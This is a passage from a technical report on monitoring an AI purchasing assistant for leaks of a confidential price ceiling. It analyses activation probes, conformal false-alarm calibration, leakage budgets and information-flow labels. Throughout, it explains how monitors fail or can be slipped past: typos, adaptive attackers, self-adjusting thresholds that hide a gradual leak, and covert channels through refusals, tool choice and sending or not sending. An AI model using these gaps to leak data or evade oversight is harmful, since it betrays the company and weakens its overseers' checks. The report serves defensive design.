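Other guarantees hold on average over a stated distribution, such as "this monitor flags at most 1% of harmless emails like the ones we sent in October". Such a guarantee doesn't cover any particular email, and it may stop holding when the company's emails change, for example because it starts buying from different suppliers.

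A local guarantee covers small changes to a tested input. GIF's soundness theorem is local because it holds only for small changes to the embeddings. A linear probe also has a local guarantee. At the default threshold, it raises an alarm when the score $w \cdot h + b$ is above 0, and moving the hidden state $h$ by a distance $\delta$ changes the score by at most $\lVert w \rVert \delta$. If the score is 2 and $\lVert w \rVert$ is 0.5, the alarm stays on for any movement shorter than 4.

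But people edit the text rather than the hidden state itself, and a small edit can move the hidden state a long way. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo causes a large shift at the changed token and that this shift fades quickly over the following tokens. The model usually still interprets the request correctly, so a probe applied close to a typo could give a different answer to effectively the same request.

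An activation monitor can support a local claim about hidden states and, if the company has enough suitable examples, an average claim. It can't support a claim about every run, because nobody has proved what a trained probe will do on inputs unlike those in its tests.

### What a probe's success and failure prove

Let $S$ be a secret and $A$ the model's activations. The information that the activations contain about the secret is

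$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer of the activations. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly for a real model. But a probe's average penalty on new examples, measured in bits, is an estimate that can only err on the high side, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the penalty from $H(S)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, which *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) uses to evaluate probes.

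Suppose half of the manufacturer's contracts have a ceiling above four million euros and half have one below, so the answer carries one bit of information. If a probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its penalty is $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, and the activations contain at least 0.85 bits about the ceiling. If another probe always gives both answers a probability of 0.5, its penalty is one bit and the bound is zero, which tells us nothing new because information is never negative. The activations could still contain the whole bit in a form this probe can't use.

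A failed probe therefore can't show that a secret is absent. *PASS* (2025), a paper on removing private attributes from data, proves that the information left after any classifier fails is "unknown and potentially unbounded", and a better classifier may be able to extract it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) likewise warns that "probe failure is not information-theoretic erasure". According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a representation can affect a model's behaviour even when a tested probe can't decode it. If a probe detects nothing while the assistant writes to Brandt, the ceiling may still be influencing the email.

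There is also a limit to what a successful probe can add. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed model computes its activations from the text it has read. If $O$ is all of that text and $Y$ is whether the agent will do something unsafe, then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

so the activations contain nothing about $Y$ that an ideal reader of the text couldn't work out. Real classifiers aren't ideal readers, and a probe can still be cheaper or need fewer examples because the model has already done the reading. But the result makes it less surprising that Sinha's word-counting classifier predicted unsafe tool calls about as well as the best probe.

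### A leakage budget needs an upper bound

To ensure that a leak stays below ten bits, a company needs an upper bound on the leak. NIMBUS, Chauhan and Revankar's running total, adds up lower bounds, so it can't provide one. It also compares the real secret with only 16 false ones, which limits the score for any answer to $\log_2 17 \approx 4.09$ bits.

Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be any of 8,192 amounts, so it contains 13 bits of information. If the assistant states it in one email, it leaks all 13 bits, but NIMBUS records at most 4.09. On a ten-bit budget, the conversation would appear to have almost six bits left. Chauhan and Revankar accept this and don't claim that NIMBUS enforces a hard limit. They rely on their other detectors to catch large leaks in a single turn.

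Comparing the secret with 8,191 false ones would raise the maximum score to 13 bits. The work needed to measure larger leaks grows quickly, for other methods as well as NIMBUS. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound calculated from $N$ samples can't exceed roughly the logarithm of $N$ if it has to work for every distribution, so each extra bit multiplies the number of samples needed. Even with unlimited samples, the result would be a lower bound, so a low score wouldn't show that little had leaked.

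An upper bound on a leak has to come from what an outsider could receive. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, proposes giving each sink its own budget of bits, which refills at a fixed rate. A block of $n$ characters from a 64-character alphabet can carry at most $6n$ bits, so the system can deduct 120 bits for a 20-character block without knowing what it means. This never underestimates what the block leaks but often greatly overestimates it, since the block might be a harmless order number.

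### Calibrating the false-alarm rate

A company can get a real average guarantee about false alarms through conformal calibration. It collects $n$ harmless cases that it didn't use to train the monitor and records their scores. For a new case with score $s$, it then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless cases that score at least } s}{n+1}$$

and raises an alarm if $p$ is no higher than the false-alarm rate it has chosen.

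With 19 harmless emails and a target of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm only when a new email outscores all 19, which gives $p = 1/20$. If the new email is also harmless and comes from the same kind of traffic, each of the 20 emails is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20, or less if scores can tie. The argument requires the emails to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

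The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches leaks. A monitor that gave every email a random score would satisfy it, flagging 5% of harmless emails and catching 5% of leaks. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used older language models to identify phishing and spam, and showed how much the guarantee can reduce detection. With a false-alarm target of 1% and scores from Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration cut false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o used only ten different scores, so the calibration had to use a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, much stricter than the company in this example would want.

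The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration emails. By bad luck, all 19 might have unusually low scores, and the resulting threshold would raise too many alarms for as long as the company used it. Gao uses a stricter method that gives 95% confidence in the particular threshold. If the company sets the threshold at the highest of $m$ harmless scores, the chance that all of them fall outside the top 5% of harmless traffic is $0.95^m$. To get this below 5%, it needs

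$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 independent cases. A false-alarm rate of 1% takes 299. The rate of 0.001% that would keep false alarms from outnumbering catches, when ten in a million tool results contain attacks, takes about 300,000.

Even a well-calibrated probe with a high AUROC can be useless as an alarm. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. This can happen because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks all the cases, while an alarm depends only on the highest scores, and some harmless cases can score higher than the attacks. The sample was small, and each case combined up to ten attempts at one task. Activations helped considerably in two other tests. In one, on recognising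 high-stakes requests, adding them to a text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

A monitor can also raise more false alarms in use than it was calibrated for. On AgentDojo, two monitors calibrated for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% in the test, a difference too large to be chance. The harmless test cases evidently differed from the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues give a bound on this increase. If the two distributions of harmless cases differ by $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), a monitor calibrated for 1% false alarms can produce at most $1\% + \varepsilon$, but a company rarely knows $\varepsilon$.

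Calibrating on individual tool calls allows a higher false alarm rate per task. If a harmless task involves 20 tool calls, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the task has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of triggering at least one. To control the rate per task, the company has to calibrate on the highest score from each task.

Some monitors adjust their own thresholds to keep the alarm rate on target as traffic changes. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this adjustment can also hide a slow fault. If the purchasing assistant gradually revealed more about its budget, the monitor's scores would rise, the threshold would rise with them, and the alarm rate would stay on target.

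No comparable guarantee limits misses when an adversary chooses the inputs. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that detection rates can fall substantially when attackers adapt to a probe, so a rate measured on ordinary attacks doesn't apply to adaptive ones.

### Combining an alarm with a label gate

A company can use a probe alongside a label gate, like the policy engine in FIDES. A call then runs only if the gate permits it and the probe doesn't raise an alarm.

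Explicit secrecy still holds when an activation alarm is added to the label check, because it is a property of the commands that actually ran, and all of them passed the check. An alarm may send the agent down a different path, but each later call must pass the same check, so the combined system permits no path that the label check alone would block. If the alarm misses a leak, the company is no worse off than with the label check alone, but a false alarm blocks a legitimate action.

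The extra alarm is most useful where the labels are wrong or permissive. For example, if an employee types a ceiling into the request, FIDES normally treats it as public, but a probe might catch an email that contains it.

A company may be more tempted to use the probe the other way round, to lift blocks. Once the assistant has read the contract, the gate blocks even an honest request for a quote, and a probe that could recognise honest requests would let the assistant get on with its work. But for every email that the probe can release, the guarantee is now only as good as the probe. If it misses a share $\beta$ of leaks, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts gets through is

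$$1 - (1-\beta)^n$$

| Share of leaks missed | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

An attempt can be any email in which the assistant mentions its budget to be helpful, even if no attacker is involved. Treating the probe's misses as independent is an assumption, and the real chance of a leak could be lower or higher. With a 5% miss rate, if the assistant kept sending the same email from the same context, the probe would produce the same result each time, so the chance of a leak would stay at 5%. If no two attempts could both be missed, 20 attempts would make a leak certain.

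A probe can also help with label creep without releasing anything itself. The company could use it to choose which documents to leave out when the model rewrites an email, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method. It could also use the probe to rank blocked emails for human review. The reviewer would still decide whether to release each email, so the company would rely on the reviewer's judgment rather than on the probe's miss rate.

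### When a refusal reveals the secret

Adding an alarm preserves explicit secrecy but can break noninterference. Suppose the assistant sends the same request to Adler, Brandt and Corvo whatever the ceiling is, so the emails reveal nothing. The manufacturer then adds a probe that reads the model's hidden state after the model has read the contract. If the ceiling is below Corvo's price of 4.6 million, the hidden state may reflect that Corvo is too expensive, and the probe may happen to flag the email to Corvo and stop it from being sent. Corvo could then infer from receiving an email that the ceiling is at least 4.6 million, which is the leak that writing to all three was meant to prevent.

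If the secret alone determines whether a refusal occurs, and an outsider expects one with probability $q$, seeing the outcome reveals on average

$$u(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. This is one bit when both outcomes are equally likely and 0.47 bits when $q$ is 0.1. A refusal that also depends on chance reveals less.

One bit may be tolerable, but the leak grows if the agent can try again. Garby and colleagues make this objection to CaMeL's retry loop. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues raised the broader problem in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, which covers ordinary programs that leak information through whether they finish. Twenty attempts, each visibly allowed or refused, can reveal up to 20 bits. If the application ends the task at the first refusal, an outsider can see only which of the 20 attempts was refused, or that none was. That leaves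 21 possibilities, or at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits, provided the attempts don't otherwise depend on the secret.

Even if the refusal notice is private, an outsider who was expecting a message can learn something from its absence. Metere notes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending. The notice should also carry the labels of everything the monitor used. In FIDES, the planner may not have read the contract, because the text is in a variable. If the monitor has read activations from a quarantined model that did see the contract, telling the planner "blocked" reveals something about it. Without those labels, the planner's next email could depend on the contract and still count as public.

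### How much the choice of tools can reveal

Labels that enforce only explicit secrecy permit leaks through an agent's choices, but a company can put an upper limit on them by counting. If an agent chooses among $n$ tools, one choice reveals at most $\log_2 n$ bits. With eight tools and ten calls, there are $8^{10} = 2^{30}$ possible sequences, so the sequence reveals at most

$$10 \times \log_2 8 = 30 \text{ bits}$$

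If the agent can also stop early, the number of calls becomes part of the message, but this raises the limit only to about 30.2 bits.

Unlike a probe's detection rate, this limit holds regardless of what the model has learned or which inputs were tested. It also holds whatever the outsider already believes about the secret. A password check usually reveals almost nothing, but it would reveal one bit, its limit, if both outcomes were equally likely (*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, 2010).

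An adversary can't raise the limit by choosing each question after seeing the previous answer, either. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) analyzes this strategy. It can make the adversary faster, but if the system's possible secrets fall into only $K$ groups that any series of questions could tell apart, the total leak can't exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, which is three bits for eight groups.

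The limit for tool choice leaves out the arguments and timing of the calls. If each of the ten calls could also go to any of 1,000 recipients, there would be 8,000 options per call and a limit of about 130 bits. On the other hand, the tool-choice limit assumes that the outsider sees every call, whereas Brandt sees only the emails that reach Brandt.

Thirty bits is also more than the 23 that are enough to identify the price ceiling to the euro. To make the limit useful, the manufacturer would have to give the assistant fewer options once the assistant has read the contract. With two tools and three calls, the limit would be three bits.

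Real agents' choices do reveal what they know. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested four agents that browse the web, including Codex and OpenHands. From the pages an agent chose to open, an outside website could recover the main concepts in users' questions with an average F1 of 0.89, although the agent never sent the questions. In one test the agent had four options, so its choice could reveal at most two bits. The observer worked out what the agent was looking for in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. If the four possibilities were equally likely, the choice must have revealed at least

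$$2 - u(0.062) - 0.062\log_2 3 \approx 1.57 \text{ bits}$$

by a standard result called Fano's inequality. Here decoding provides the lower bound and counting provides the upper one, and the true leak lies between 1.57 and 2 bits.

FIDES and three other defences changed the researchers' success by less than 0.03. This is consistent with FIDES's proof, because explicit secrecy permits these leaks. A different defence reduced the F1 from 0.89 to 0.39. The agent fetched a fixed number of pages, chosen without using private information, and then picked the ones it needed from its local copies. Like writing to all three suppliers and deciding afterwards which quotes to consider, this works because the outsider no longer sees the decision.

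### What activations can't supply

A probe on the agent's own model needs access to that model's activations, which a company renting a closed model usually doesn't have. The company can still run a small open model over the agent's transcripts, as Dong and colleagues did for injections. Probes are also limited by what they were trained on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes its probe as enforcing one fixed policy for one model, and whether it transfers to other deployed systems is still unknown. Kramár and colleagues also found that changes in the kind of input remained difficult to handle, both for probes and for language models used as classifiers.

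Every update to the model can change its activations, so an old threshold is no longer guaranteed to work as intended. After an update to the scoring system, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the system, collecting new harmless examples, scoring them, and recalculating the threshold, in that order, before deploying it. The company can't follow these steps if a vendor updates the model without notice.

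The harmless examples are a weak point. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-harmless cases aren't a random sample, because they come from messages that a system cleared or an analyst happened to review. A leak that nobody noticed may also be counted as harmless. If the manufacturer calibrated on 99 emails with a target of 1%, and one of them had revealed a ceiling without anyone noticing, the monitor would flag only emails that scored higher than that leak.

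Even if a probe could detect exactly what the assistant was about to send, somebody would still have to decide which data is confidential and who may receive it. The figure "4.2 million" might be a secret ceiling in one contract and a published price in another. Brandt might be barred from seeing it on Friday but allowed to on Monday, after signing a new agreement. If the agreement isn't in the model's context, the model's activations will be the same on both days, and only an up-to-date list of recipients can show that Friday's email is a leak and Monday's isn't.
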